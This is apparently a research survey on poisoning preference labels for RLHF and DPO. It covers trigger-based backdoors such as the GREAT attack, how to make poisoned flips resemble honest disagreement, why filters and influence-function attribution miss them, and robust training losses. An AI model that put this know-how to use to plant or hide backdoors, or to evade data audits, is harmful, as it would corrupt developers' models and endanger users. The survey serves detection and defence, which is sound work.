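The model closest to deliberate poisoning is malicious noise, which Valiant proposed and Kearns and Li developed. With probability $\eta$, an adversary replaces an honest example with anything at all. As *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes, no amount of data then allows a program to learn any nontrivial set of rules to within an error of $\varepsilon$ if

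$$\eta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

To see why, suppose two rules differ only on one subject, which makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of honest examples. Honest examples on that subject are then a share $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ of the whole dataset, where $\eta$ is the adversary's share. If the adversary adds equally many examples on the subject with the opposite labels, so that $\eta = (1-\eta)\varepsilon$, the labels on it split evenly. The dataset then looks the same whichever rule is true, and solving for $\eta$ gives the limit.

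At a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, the targeted subject can make up about 0.5 percent of the honest data, and honest mistakes allow it to be larger. If annotators mislabel 13 percent of pairs, an attacker who flips 212 correct labels can leave the labels evenly split on a subject with 573 pairs, which is 1.3 percent of the dataset.

This result comes closest to proving that nobody can recognise poisoned labels, but it applies only to someone with no other evidence. For example, experts who rechecked that subject would find about half of the labels wrong instead of 13 percent. The theorem also counts only errors on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't cover attacks triggered by a secret word that ordinary users never type.

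### Provably undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) present a stronger-sounding result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their scenario, a company trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer by slightly altering any input. No efficient program without the key can tell the classifier from a clean one, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

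One version works for any classifier, but its guarantee holds only if the client can query the classifier but not look inside. The other version's guarantee holds even if the client inspects every parameter and all the training data, but this version works only for certain simple classifiers. These take a weighted sum of many features of the form $\cos(2\pi(g\cdot x+b))$, where $x$ is the input, $g$ is a random vector and $b$ is a random number.

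The company draws the vectors $g$ so that each one's product with the secret key is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 1.5. Adding the key to the input then shifts each cosine by about half a turn, plus any whole turns, so every feature changes sign and so does the classifier's answer. The vectors look like ordinary random ones to anyone without the key.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this second version with two standard scientific Python libraries. They ran statistical tests on the parameters and the outputs and found no sign of the backdoor. These results are much weaker evidence that the backdoor is undetectable than the proof, which covers every efficient test but depends on the cryptographic assumption. They did not try to verify that assumption.

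None of this shows that poisoned preference labels are undetectable. The attacker in the proof controls the random numbers used in training, which no annotator does, and the labels are all honest, so a label audit would find nothing. The proof also doesn't cover language models. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted by poisoning data would usually be detectable, because statistical filters have worked on poisoned images. Those filters have done much worse on preference data.

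### What a filter has to assume

Every filter depends on an assumption about how poisoned examples differ from honest ones. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show why, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier then leaned towards "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. But a classifier trained on the original photographs also answers "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to a picture. Nothing in the data marks the hat as an attack and the tennis ball as an ordinary feature.

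The experiments use only images, but the argument also applies to preference labels. If the labels on one subject consistently favour casual answers, that could reflect an attack or the real preferences of people who ask about it.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried four filters on DPO preference data in which 5 percent of the pairs were poisoned. All the poisoned prompts contained a trigger.

| Filter | Assumption about poisoned pairs | Result |
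|---|---|---|
| Spectral | They stand apart along the main direction in which the model's internal representations vary | No clear separation |
| Gradient clusters | They push the model in similar directions and so form their own cluster | The mostly poisoned clusters held only one to five pairs |
| High loss | The model fits them badly | Missed most of the flips, however the attacker had chosen them |
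| Low loss | The model fits them unusually well | Caught about 60 percent of the flips chosen by score, but few of the random ones |

The high-loss filter probably failed because a trigger makes flipped labels easy to learn. Once the model has learned that the trigger reverses the preference, its loss on those pairs is low. Honest mistakes have no such pattern, so their loss would stay higher, and at a 13 percent error rate there would be more than enough of them to make up the 10 percent of the dataset that the filter removed.

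The low-loss filter fits the same explanation. Pairs chosen by score have answers that the model can easily tell apart, so their loss falls very low once the model learns the trigger. If this filter also removed a tenth of the data, it did much better than random removal, catching 60 percent of the poisoned pairs instead of 10 percent. But it would still leave about 850 poisoned pairs, or 2.2 percent of the remaining data, and flips chosen by score gave the Mistral model a strong backdoor at a poisoning rate of only 1 percent. The poisoned pairs left behind may be weaker than average, and Pathmanathan and colleagues do not report retraining a model on the filtered data. The filter also discards the clearest honest labels, which a developer would want to keep.

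Monitoring the reward model's accuracy is even less useful. Wu randomly swapped 10 percent of the labels in Anthropic's full dataset of 160,800 pairs, and accuracy on clean test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. If the effect is proportional, swapping 0.5 percent would lower accuracy by about 0.05 points, a tenth of the standard error on that test set. Comparing the model's answers with a clean model's, pair by pair, detected the 10 percent corruption 64 percent of the time, but this requires a model trained on data that the developer already knows to be clean.

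### Triggers in ordinary language

A rare secret word is the easiest trigger to search for, because counting words can reveal it. GREAT, a 2025 attack, uses angry language instead. Dutta and colleagues added angry sentences to violent requests in Anthropic's harmlessness data and flipped the labels to favour harmful answers. They wanted the model to comply with violent requests expressed angrily, even when it had never seen the angry sentences before.

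They had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry sentences and chose a varied selection for the poisoned prompts. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, they used 100 different sentences about four times each. Adding these sentences raised the prompts' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, by 2.7 percent, while the secret word from the jailbreak experiment raised it by 59 percent.

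At that rate, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 72 percent of violent requests with new angry sentences. Most of the experiments used DPO. The attack also worked with PPO, though its success rate on new sentences was three to four percentage points lower on the two models tested.

The poisoning does not account for all of the 72 percent. A model poisoned with the secret word, with no angry sentences added to its training data, gave harmful answers to 48 percent of the same kind of request, so the added angry sentences may have contributed only about 24 points. Dutta and colleagues give no figure for an unpoisoned model.

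The attack's stealth is also doubtful. Only a quarter of the prompts in a control set were violent requests, yet the poisoned model gave harmful answers to 24 percent of the set. It must have complied with many violent requests without the trigger, given harmful answers to harmless prompts, or both. Either behavior could expose the poisoning in ordinary safety testing, unless the model already behaved this way before it was poisoned.

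Dutta and colleagues then tested six defences on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, with 10 percent of the data poisoned. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on new angry sentences 75.8 percent of the time.

| Defence | What it does | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ONION | Removes training examples with unusually surprising words | 70.5% |
| Spectral signatures | Removes outliers in a numerical representation of the text | 72.5% |
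| Activation clustering | Splits the examples into two clusters and removes the smaller | 75.2% |
| BEEAR | Retrains the model to resist possible triggers | 72.7% |
| CleanGen | Replaces suspicious words as the model writes | 72.3% |
| WAG | Averages the model with a clean one | 53.2% |

The averaging method, WAG, did best, but it needs a clean model and gives it half the weight. When the poisoned model had 70 percent of the weight, the attack succeeded 66 percent of the time. The spectral result is weak evidence about that method in general, because Dutta and colleagues used a ready-made text encoder that had never been trained on the poisoned labels, while the original method looks for traces that the poison leaves inside the trained model.

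They also asked GPT-5.2 to pick out 50 poisoned examples among 450 clean ones. It did better when they told it more about the attack. The best-informed version knew that the anger often had nothing to do with the request, because the researchers had attached the sentences at random. An attacker who wrote coherent angry prompts would leave no such clue. (The printed instructions for the auditor with partial knowledge are identical to those for the least informed one, so it is unclear what that auditor knew.)

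One example in ten was poisoned in this test, which makes the auditor look more useful than it would be at lower rates. If an auditor catches 90 percent of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones, two thirds of the examples it flags at that rate would be poisoned, compared with only about one in twelve at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent.

None of these defences compares the labels with the judgements of other annotators. The poisoned labels in GREAT favour answers that help violent people, which few honest annotators would prefer. If a few trusted annotators relabelled twenty angry prompts, that might be enough to expose the attack, but the defender would first have to think of grouping the data by anger.

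### Does hiding weaken an attack?

In experiments on DPO, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that flipping labels was most effective on pairs where a clean model was most confident. Honest annotators seldom disagree on such pairs, so flips that look like honest disagreement should be weaker. This is an inference that no published experiment has tested directly.

The formulas given earlier allow a rough estimate of how much influence an attacker loses by flipping labels on ties instead of clear-cut pairs. Suppose that a clean model's reward gap for a pair matches the gap that honest annotators perceive. Then the weight of a flipped label in the DPO training step and the share of honest annotators who would choose the same wrong answer add up to one. On a tie, both are one half, so moving from clear-cut pairs to ties reduces the weight of each flip by about half at most.

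Poisoning ties instead of clear-cut pairs makes the attack harder to detect. Suppose an attacker wants 10,000 pairs of one kind to receive 100 more labels for the wrong answer than honest annotators would give. On clear-cut pairs with a 5 percent honest error rate, the attacker must control about 105 labels, and the excess is 4.6 standard deviations above the honest count. On ties, the attacker must control 200 labels, but the excess is only 2.0 standard deviations.

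Experiments with other training methods and goals support the trade-off even less. Rando and Tramèr found that flipping the most clear-cut pairs corrupted reward models no more overall than flipping random ones. RankPoison made answers longer by flipping labels on pairs of similar quality. Consistent with this, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* finds that in log-linear models the shift from a flip does not depend on the reward gap. Two answers can be equally good overall and still differ greatly in length or another trait the attacker wants to change.

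Wu found the opposite of the expected pattern. He swapped 30 percent of the labels in Anthropic's data, choosing either the clear-cut pairs, which had the widest reward gaps, or the close pairs, which had the narrowest. Swapping the clear-cut pairs left the reward models largely intact, but swapping the close ones nearly destroyed what they had learned. For the smaller of his two models, the preferred answer changed on 23 percent of test pairs after the clear-cut swaps and 40 percent after the close ones.

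That experiment differs greatly from a hidden attack, because it used no trigger, aimed at general damage and altered nearly a third of the data. The damage also can't have come from perfectly tied pairs, because their labels are random and stay random when reversed. Honest labels on the close pairs must still have favoured the better answer more often than not, so a careful recheck could in principle have found the change.

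The trade-off therefore depends mostly on the attacker's goal. It is severe for plainly dangerous instructions, where close pairs are rare, and may be slight for a change in style or more lenient advice. Honest noise can also be biased in the direction the attacker wants. The inconsistent annotators whom Ghafouri and colleagues studied tended to be lenient about harm, which would help hide poisoned labels meant to make a model more permissive.

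No published study appears to have required an attack to match honest disagreement both in each annotator's labels and on each pair of responses. Kusaka and colleagues minimise the number of flipped labels, but not how unusual those flips look. RankPoison and PoisonBench favour pairs of similar quality but do not account for who supplied the labels. GREAT makes the prompts look natural but leaves the labels conspicuous.

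Testing whether poisoned labels can be told apart from honest disagreement would require several labels per pair, with the annotators identified. Anthropic's 2022 data, which most of these experiments use, is unsuitable because it has one label per pair and no record of who gave it. In a proper test, researchers would give the attacker control of a few annotators and limit each one to the error rate and habits of a real, honest annotator. They would then measure how much the trained model changed and how often an auditor identified the annotators under the attacker's control.

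## Can data attribution find the labels behind a bad behaviour?

Data attribution can help an investigator who already has an example of the bad behaviour, but it is too imprecise to pick a few hundred poisoned labels out of a large dataset on its own. Attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. They look promising because a poisoned label that passes for honest disagreement must still change the model for the attack to work. No published study appears to have tested them on preference labels flipped by an attacker, so the evidence comes from simulated annotator bias, written examples and images.

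### What an influence function measures

The most direct way to measure a pair's contribution is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for each of 42,500 pairs would take 42,500 training runs. An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing a pair, by calculating how the model would change if that pair had slightly more weight in training.

Let $m_i$ be the reward gap between the preferred and the rejected answer in pair $i$, and $\ell_i = -\log\sigma(m_i)$ the loss on that pair. Training finds the parameters $\phi$ at which the average loss $L$ is lowest, so the slope $\nabla L$ is zero there. Now add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to pair $i$. The lowest point moves by some small step $\delta$, and the slope at the new point must again be zero:

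$$H\delta + \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_i \approx 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta \approx -\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. To find out whether the step does harm, the developer needs a validation set, a small collection of pairs with trusted labels. If $L_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the average loss on it, the influence of pair $i$ is the change in $L_{\mathrm{val}}$ per unit of extra weight:

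$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

A positive value means that more weight on the pair would make the model worse on the validation set.

The training gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ equals $-\sigma(-m_i)\,\nabla m_i$. The label pushes the model in the direction $\nabla m_i$, and the weight $\sigma(-m_i)$ is large when the label contradicts what the model has learned. Flipping the label reverses the direction, so a pair that helped now does harm. The validation gradient $\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}$ determines what counts as harm, so the same pair can be harmful under one validation set and helpful under another.

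The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the other labels limit the effect of any one label. In the earlier example of 100 interchangeable pairs, 75 favour the cautious answer. One more label for the careless answer pushes with a weight of 0.75 against a total curvature of $100\times0.75\times0.25 = 18.75$, so the formula predicts that the reward gap falls by 0.04. On the rare subject with ten pairs, eight of which favour caution, the predicted fall is $0.8/1.6$, or 0.50. The true values are 0.04 and 0.41. The estimate is very good when one label has little effect but becomes cruder as that effect grows, and an attacker would rather work where the effect is large.

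For DPO, the same formula holds with $\nabla m_i$ replaced by $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. Dutta and colleagues derive this version in an appendix and split the Hessian into separate directions. The agreement between a training pair and a test pair along each direction is divided by the curvature in that direction, so poison spreads most easily in flat directions, where few honest labels constrain the model.

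The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, but neither is true of a large language model. Researchers therefore add a small constant to the Hessian so that they can invert it, and judge the method by whether it finds known bad examples.

### Making it affordable

Min and colleagues trained about 42 million parameters of their reward model, in small add-on matrices, and left the rest fixed. Even so, the Hessian would have nearly two quadrillion entries. They used an approximation called DataInf, which replaces the inverse with an average of much simpler matrices, each built from the gradient $v$ of one training pair:

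$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{v}\left(I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lambda+v^{\top}v}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The calculation reduces to dot products between gradients, so it no longer requires storing or inverting a huge matrix.

The gradients themselves still take up 160 megabytes per pair, or 15.6 terabytes for 100,000 pairs. To shrink them, Min and colleagues shuffle the entries of every gradient in the same way, multiply each entry by a random sign that is also the same for all gradients, and add the entries up in 65,536 bins. This roughly preserves dot products. If a bin holds two entries with signs $s_1$ and $s_2$, the product of two compressed gradients is

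$$(s_1a_1+s_2a_2)(s_1b_1+s_2b_2) = a_1b_1+a_2b_2+s_1s_2(a_1b_2+a_2b_1)$$

and the last term averages out to zero over random signs. Each gradient shrinks to 256 kilobytes and the full set to 24.4 gigabytes. Compressing 100,000 gradients took 11.1 hours, after which the influence scores took a minute and a half. Detection was about as accurate as without compression.

Others save time by dropping the Hessian, which leaves a plain dot product between the training and validation gradients. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for DPO. Without compression, scoring 5,000 pairs on a model with one billion parameters still took about ten hours. The paper also proposes faster substitutes, including the gap between the implied rewards, which takes minutes to compute. But this measure rates a pair as useful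 when the model fits the label well, so a backdoor would probably defeat it, as it did the high-loss filter that Pathmanathan and colleagues tried.

Dropping the Hessian may weaken attribution more when the aim is to find harmful pairs. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 comparisons from OpenAI's summarization data. The plain dot product was about as good as random choice at finding the most harmful pairs, though it was better than the full influence function at finding the most helpful ones. Removing the 10 percent of pairs ranked most harmful by influence raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over training on all pairs, but the gain was not statistically significant. To save computing power, they left out the posts being summarized, so the model lacked some of the information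 behind the labels.

### Finding biased annotators

The best evidence on preference labels comes from Min and colleagues, who trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one experiment, they picked a fifth of the pairs at random and made all their labels favour the longer answer, which flipped 6.56 percent of the labels in the whole dataset. In the other, they flipped 4.17 percent of the labels to favour the more flattering answer. They chose pairs whose answers differed by less than 1.5 points on a five-point flattery scale, so these flips were not especially obvious.

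Each bias had its own validation set of pairs that opposed it. The set for length bias had 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was shorter, and the set for flattery bias had 171 pairs in which the better answer was less flattering.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen flipped pair as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Influence functions had an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery. Four other detectors, which looked for unusual internal representations or for labels in which the reward model had low confidence, scored between 0.53 and 0.62. Influence functions also did better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged the pairs directly.

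These AUCs may slightly understate the method's accuracy. Anthropic's data already contained honest mistakes, and each one counts as a false alarm when the detector flags it. In the original data, with no added flips, four raters rechecked the 100 pairs the length test marked most suspicious. They judged 47 to be mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied, compared with 13 mislabelled in the random sample of 100.

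As few as 50 validation pairs were enough, but the results depended heavily on which pairs were used. When Min and colleagues tested for length bias with pairs in which the *longer* answer was better, the AUC fell to 0.202 because the detector ranked the biased labels as the most helpful in the dataset. With concise pairs from HelpSteer2, which contains more varied prompts and newer answers, the AUC was 0.62, hardly better than the simple detectors. A company that buys its training labels from one vendor and writes its own validation set could easily have a similar mismatch between the two.

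An imperfect validation set also makes high ratings hard to trust. Zhang and colleagues sorted 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback into thirds by estimated usefulness and continued DPO training on each third. The middle third worked best. The top third helped at first but then led to overfitting, and the bottom third made the models worse, as expected. They also found that a pair can help one model and harm another, so a dataset supplier cannot make one cleaned version that suits every customer.

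Min and colleagues simulated biased annotators rather than an adversary. They knew which bias to look for, flipped labels at random among the affected pairs, and put no trigger in the prompts. RankPoison, which makes a model's answers longer, is the attack most similar to their length experiment. Its flipped labels might be easier to detect because the paired answers differ greatly in length, or harder because the answers are similar in quality. Nobody seems to have run the detector on these labels.

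Correcting labels by influence can also overcorrect. Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the most suspicious pairs, one and a half times as many as they had originally flipped. Accuracy on the concise validation pairs rose from 49.9 to 64.1 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for a model trained on the original data. But accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was better fell from 44.9 to 38.1 percent, so the correction had replaced one bias with the opposite one. These retraining results are shaky because the model trained on the original data was right on only about 49 percent of the two groups together.

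### How many flagged pairs are poisoned?

Even with an AUC of 0.80, most of a detector's alarms would be false because poisoned pairs are so rare. Suppose a developer runs a detector on 42,537 pairs, of which 212 are poisoned. If it catches 80 percent of the poisoned pairs (170) and wrongly flags 20 percent of the 42,325 clean ones (8,465), only about 2 percent of the 8,635 flagged pairs are poisoned.

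A false-alarm rate of 20 percent is also an optimistic assumption. When Min and colleagues set their detector to catch 80 percent of the flipped labels, it wrongly flagged 34 percent of the unflipped labels in the length experiment and 51 percent in the flattery experiment.

| Clean pairs wrongly flagged | Pairs flagged in total | Share of them poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | About 340 | 50% |
| 20% | 8,635 | 2.0% |
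| 34%, as for length | About 14,400 | 1.2% |
| 51%, as for flattery | About 21,800 | 0.8% |

The detector saves effort because experts would recheck only 8,635 pairs, a fifth of the dataset. But if honest mistakes are as common among those pairs as elsewhere, the experts would also find at least 1,100 of them, with no way to tell these mistakes from the 170 poisoned labels. Another 42 poisoned pairs would remain in the unflagged data. A developer who deleted everything flagged would lose a fifth of the data, including many labels on the contested subjects where human judgment is most needed.

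The flags are more useful for comparing groups of pairs. If all 212 poisoned pairs contain a word that appears nowhere else, the detector flags about 170 of them, compared with the 42 expected from false alarms alone. If one annotator labelled 425 pairs, including all the poisoned ones, the detector flags half of that annotator's pairs instead of a fifth. Either pattern would be convincing even if the developer had searched through thousands of words and annotators. Comparing groups this way combines attribution with the search for suspicious groups, and it needs far fewer new labels than random rechecking.

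### Starting from the bad behaviour

The calculation assumes that the detector works on the attack. Influence scores computed with ordinary validation pairs may miss a backdoor entirely. If the reward model has learned to reverse its preference only when a prompt contains a secret word, the poisoned pairs barely affect its loss on prompts without that word, so their influence on the validation set is close to zero. The validation set must include prompts with the secret word to expose the poisoned pairs, and a developer who had such prompts would already know about the backdoor.

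The same holds for any narrow change. If poisoned labels have made a model careless about one drug, attribution using a validation set about cooking and programming won't flag them. Attribution needs at least one example of the bad behaviour, or a good guess about what it might be, so it is better suited to investigation than to screening. After the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI had plenty of bad answers to start an investigation with, but bad advice about one rare drug might produce no complaints for months.

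Tracing a known bad answer back to the training data can be very accurate, at least when the data consists of written examples. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 instructions and answers. In 5 percent of the examples, they put a trigger in front of the instruction and changed the sentiment of the answer. The backdoor worked on more than 99 percent of new prompts with the trigger. They then ranked all the training examples by how likely each was to have caused a given bad answer.

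Gradient-based methods, including influence functions, did little better than chance. At best, 5 to 10 percent of the 100 examples they ranked as most suspicious were poisoned, depending on the model, while a random choice would give 5 percent. With Li and colleagues' own method, representation gradient tracing, virtually all of the top 100 were poisoned on every model.

Their method uses the model's internal activations instead of its parameters. For each example, it combines the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise the prompt, with the gradient at the first token of the answer, which indicates how those activations would have to change to begin that answer. It then ranks the training examples by how closely they match the bad answer in both. Li and colleagues argue that the effect of one example on billions of parameters is spread too thinly to give a clear signal.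 They also found that gradients are larger for short answers, so methods based on raw dot products partly sort examples by length. On a 7-billion-parameter model, their method took 22 minutes, while the classic influence function took 20 hours.

The backdoor test was easy for an investigator who already had a triggered prompt. All the poisoned examples began with the same short string, so a text search would have found them just as well. The test with factual errors is more informative. In it, 100 of 1,000 examples replaced silver with sodium or Canada with Korea. About 88 to 98 percent of the top 100 suspects were corrupted, depending on the model and the error, although the corrupted examples again had something in common, this time their subject.

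A flipped preference label would be harder to trace in this way. Flipping the label leaves the prompt and both answers unchanged, so only the gradient half of the comparison could reveal it. The method also compares one single answer with another, so it would need a new definition for pairs. It measures similarity, whereas an influence function is meant to estimate what would happen if the example had less weight.

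Searching for the training data behind a bad answer can work much worse when the search starts from the model's own answer instead of a reference answer. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, compared the two on a small model, Pythia-1b, using a simple gradient dot product to find unsafe training data. Scores ran from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. In one test, the search scored 0.999 with reference answers and 0.004 with the model's own unsafe responses. In another, the score fell from 0.483 to 0.006, though in a third it rose from 0.084 to 0.210. The benchmark therefore uses reference answers, which an investigator who has only a user's complaint would have to write first.

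Some investigators don't use gradients. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a tool for code-completion models that extracts the features malicious completions have in common and searches the training data for examples that share them. This method suits code better than labels, because an attack on code must insert something recognisable, while a poisoned label adds no text to search for.

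### Screening a million examples

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) offers the best case for attribution as a screening tool. The researchers left out the Hessian and computed gradients only for the last four blocks of a small model's layers, so they could process all 939,343 instruction examples in the Tülu 3 training data in about an hour on eight high-end processors.

They compared each example with 43,469 prompts and unsafe answers from a public safety dataset, removed the 20 percent that matched most closely, and fine-tuned three small models on the rest. They then tried to jailbreak each model by adding an optimised string of characters to harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7 to 37 percent for Qwen, from 38 to 30 percent for Llama and from 48 to 41 percent for Olmo. Removing the same amount of data chosen by an AI judge that read the text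 made almost no difference. The models' general abilities changed little.

So a developer can screen data without having seen a specific failure, as long as a broad collection of unsafe answers covers what might go wrong. But the method discards almost 188,000 examples for a moderate gain, and removing 40 percent of the data made the Llama model slightly worse than removing nothing. The data contained no deliberate poison. Reddy and colleagues used written answers, not preference pairs, and tested only general safety. They suggest using the method to find data that encourages flattery but have not tried it.

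Their other experiment is closer to a hidden attack. Models fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes become malicious on unrelated subjects, even though the training data contains only code. Reddy and colleagues collected such malicious answers and compared their gradients with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure pieces of code. For a fine-tuned Mistral model, this comparison distinguished insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.865. The gradients therefore linked the insecure code to malicious advice that someone reading the code could not have predicted.

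For a Qwen model, however, the AUC was only 0.604. Before fine-tuning on the insecure code, the AUC was close to chance for both models, at 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen, so the connection appeared only after fine-tuning. It also did not carry over reliably between models. The Mistral model could trace malicious answers written by Qwen almost as well as its own (0.832), but when the Qwen model traced Mistral's answers, the AUC was 0.247, so secure code looked more suspicious than insecure code. For a subtle effect of this kind, a developer would have to train the model, notice the problem and then trace it with that same model.

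### Examples that work only together

Influence functions score one example at a time, and the usual way to judge a group is to add up the scores. Adding fails when examples reinforce or duplicate one another. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can fail badly for backdoors planted through written examples. In one small test, a backdoor worked 0 percent of the time with two poisoned examples, 33 percent with three and 76 percent with four. Four copies of the example that was strongest on its own had no effect.

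Removing one of those four examples would cause a large drop, but removing one from a much larger set might cause none. If an investigator removed one of 212 poisoned pairs, the other 211 would probably preserve the backdoor. The influence formula reflects this. Once the reward gap on a poisoned pair reaches 3 in the attacker's favour, the pair's weight $\sigma(-m_i)$ is only 0.05, so each poisoned label seems unimportant because the attack has succeeded. Removing suspects in groups and retraining would be a better test, but there are far too many possible groups to try unless something else, such as a shared annotator, suggests where to look.

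Clean examples can also be part of the cause. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, some poisoned data had no effect until they added clean data on the same task. Deleting either the clean or the poisoned data would then remove the backdoor, so it is not obvious how an attribution method should divide responsibility between them.

Preference data can pass on a bad behaviour that no single pair contains. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces sycophancy in two families of open models to seemingly neutral pairs used for DPO. The sycophancy came, unintentionally, from the models that had written the answers, and the researchers advise developers to take both answers in a pair from models that are about equally sycophantic. If every pair pushes the model slightly in the same direction, there may be no small set of responsible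 pairs for attribution to find, and it would be more useful to identify the source of the answers.

### Attackers who know about attribution

*TraceGuard* (2026), a study of poison filters for models that handle several kinds of data, notes that once defenders rely on a feature to recognise poison, attackers usually optimise it away. It therefore looks for properties that an attacker cannot suppress without weakening the attack. The total influence of the poisoned data on the bad behaviour seems to be one such property, since it has to be large for the attack to work. However, an attacker who controls more data can spread that influence over more examples so that none of them stands out.

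The few tests of this used images. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) uses influence to find the poisoned examples and the input the attack targets. It looks for inputs on which a few training examples have unusually high influence. The developer therefore does not need to have noticed any bad behaviour, but the target must be among the inputs checked. When the attacker chose which images to poison to evade the method, its score for finding them fell by 7 percent, to 0.93 out of 1. The researchers see more risk when the target is so easy to influence that very few poisoned examples are enough. A subject with only ten pairs in a preference dataset fits that description.

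*SAGE* (2026) offers investigators another way to begin, by searching for poisoned images that resemble a few confirmed ones. Attackers could respond by making the poisoned images less alike, a possibility the researchers discuss but leave for future work to test.

For preference pairs, the nearest evidence comes from tests of ordinary statistical detectors. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) used adversarial optimisation to build poisoned pairs for an image generator. The best detectors, which flagged unusual reward gaps, had an AUC of at most 0.67. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of clean pairs, they caught at most 8.6 percent of the poisoned ones. On the dataset with 212 poisoned pairs, that would mean at most 18 correct alarms and about 2,100 false ones.

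An attacker who can only flip labels has less room to adapt, because the prompts and answers are fixed. It is unknown whether flips on near-ties, which people are least likely to suspect, would also have lower influence scores. In log-linear models trained with DPO, the shift caused by a flip does not depend on the reward gap between the two answers, so flips that are hard for people to recognise need not be hard to find with attribution.

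## Can training tolerate poisoned labels that nobody has found?

Training can tolerate many scattered mistakes, but no published method reliably protects a language model against a small number of flipped labels aimed at one subject. The strongest guarantee for preference data covers at most nine altered pairs. Training defences are still attractive because they do not require anyone to identify the labels the attacker changed.

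### Corrections for random mistakes

Two simple changes to the DPO loss deal with noisy labels. Both need an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$. If $L(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss on a pair and $L(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss with the label swapped, they are

$$L_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l)+\varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)$$

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

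Conservative DPO, also known as label smoothing, assumes every label has a small chance of being wrong, which keeps the model from fitting any of them too confidently. Robust DPO subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels to the loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves that if each label is flipped independently with the same probability $\varepsilon$, the robust loss equals the loss on clean labels on average.

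Suppose 80 percent of honest labels on a subject favour the cautious answer, and random flips at a rate of $\varepsilon = 10$ percent lower this to 74 percent. If $p$ is the observed share, robust DPO trains the model as if the share were $(p-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 80 percent again. Conservative DPO trains it as if the share were $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$, which is about 69 percent.

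The correction also works in practice when the flips are random. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and flipped 40 percent of the labels at random. Robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as training on clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. However, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data, or about 1.6 times as much at a flip rate of 10 percent.

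A developer also has to choose $\varepsilon$, and sources disagree about realistic values. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 0.05 to 0.2, while *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise levels of 20 to 40 percent.

No choice of $\varepsilon$ solves the problem of concentrated flips. In the earlier example of a rare subject with ten pairs, eight labels favoured caution until the attacker flipped five of them. These are the best reward gaps in favour of the cautious answer, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

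| Loss | Honest labels | After five flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1.39 | −0.85 |
| Conservative DPO | 1.05 | −0.66 |
| Robust DPO | 1.95 | −1.10 |

Conservative DPO moves the observed share of labels favoring an answer towards one half, and robust DPO moves it away from one half. Neither moves it across one half, so neither can change which answer comes first. Five flips among tens of thousands of pairs hardly affect the average flip rate, even though the rate on this subject is 50 percent. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 to match that rate would make robust DPO divide by zero.

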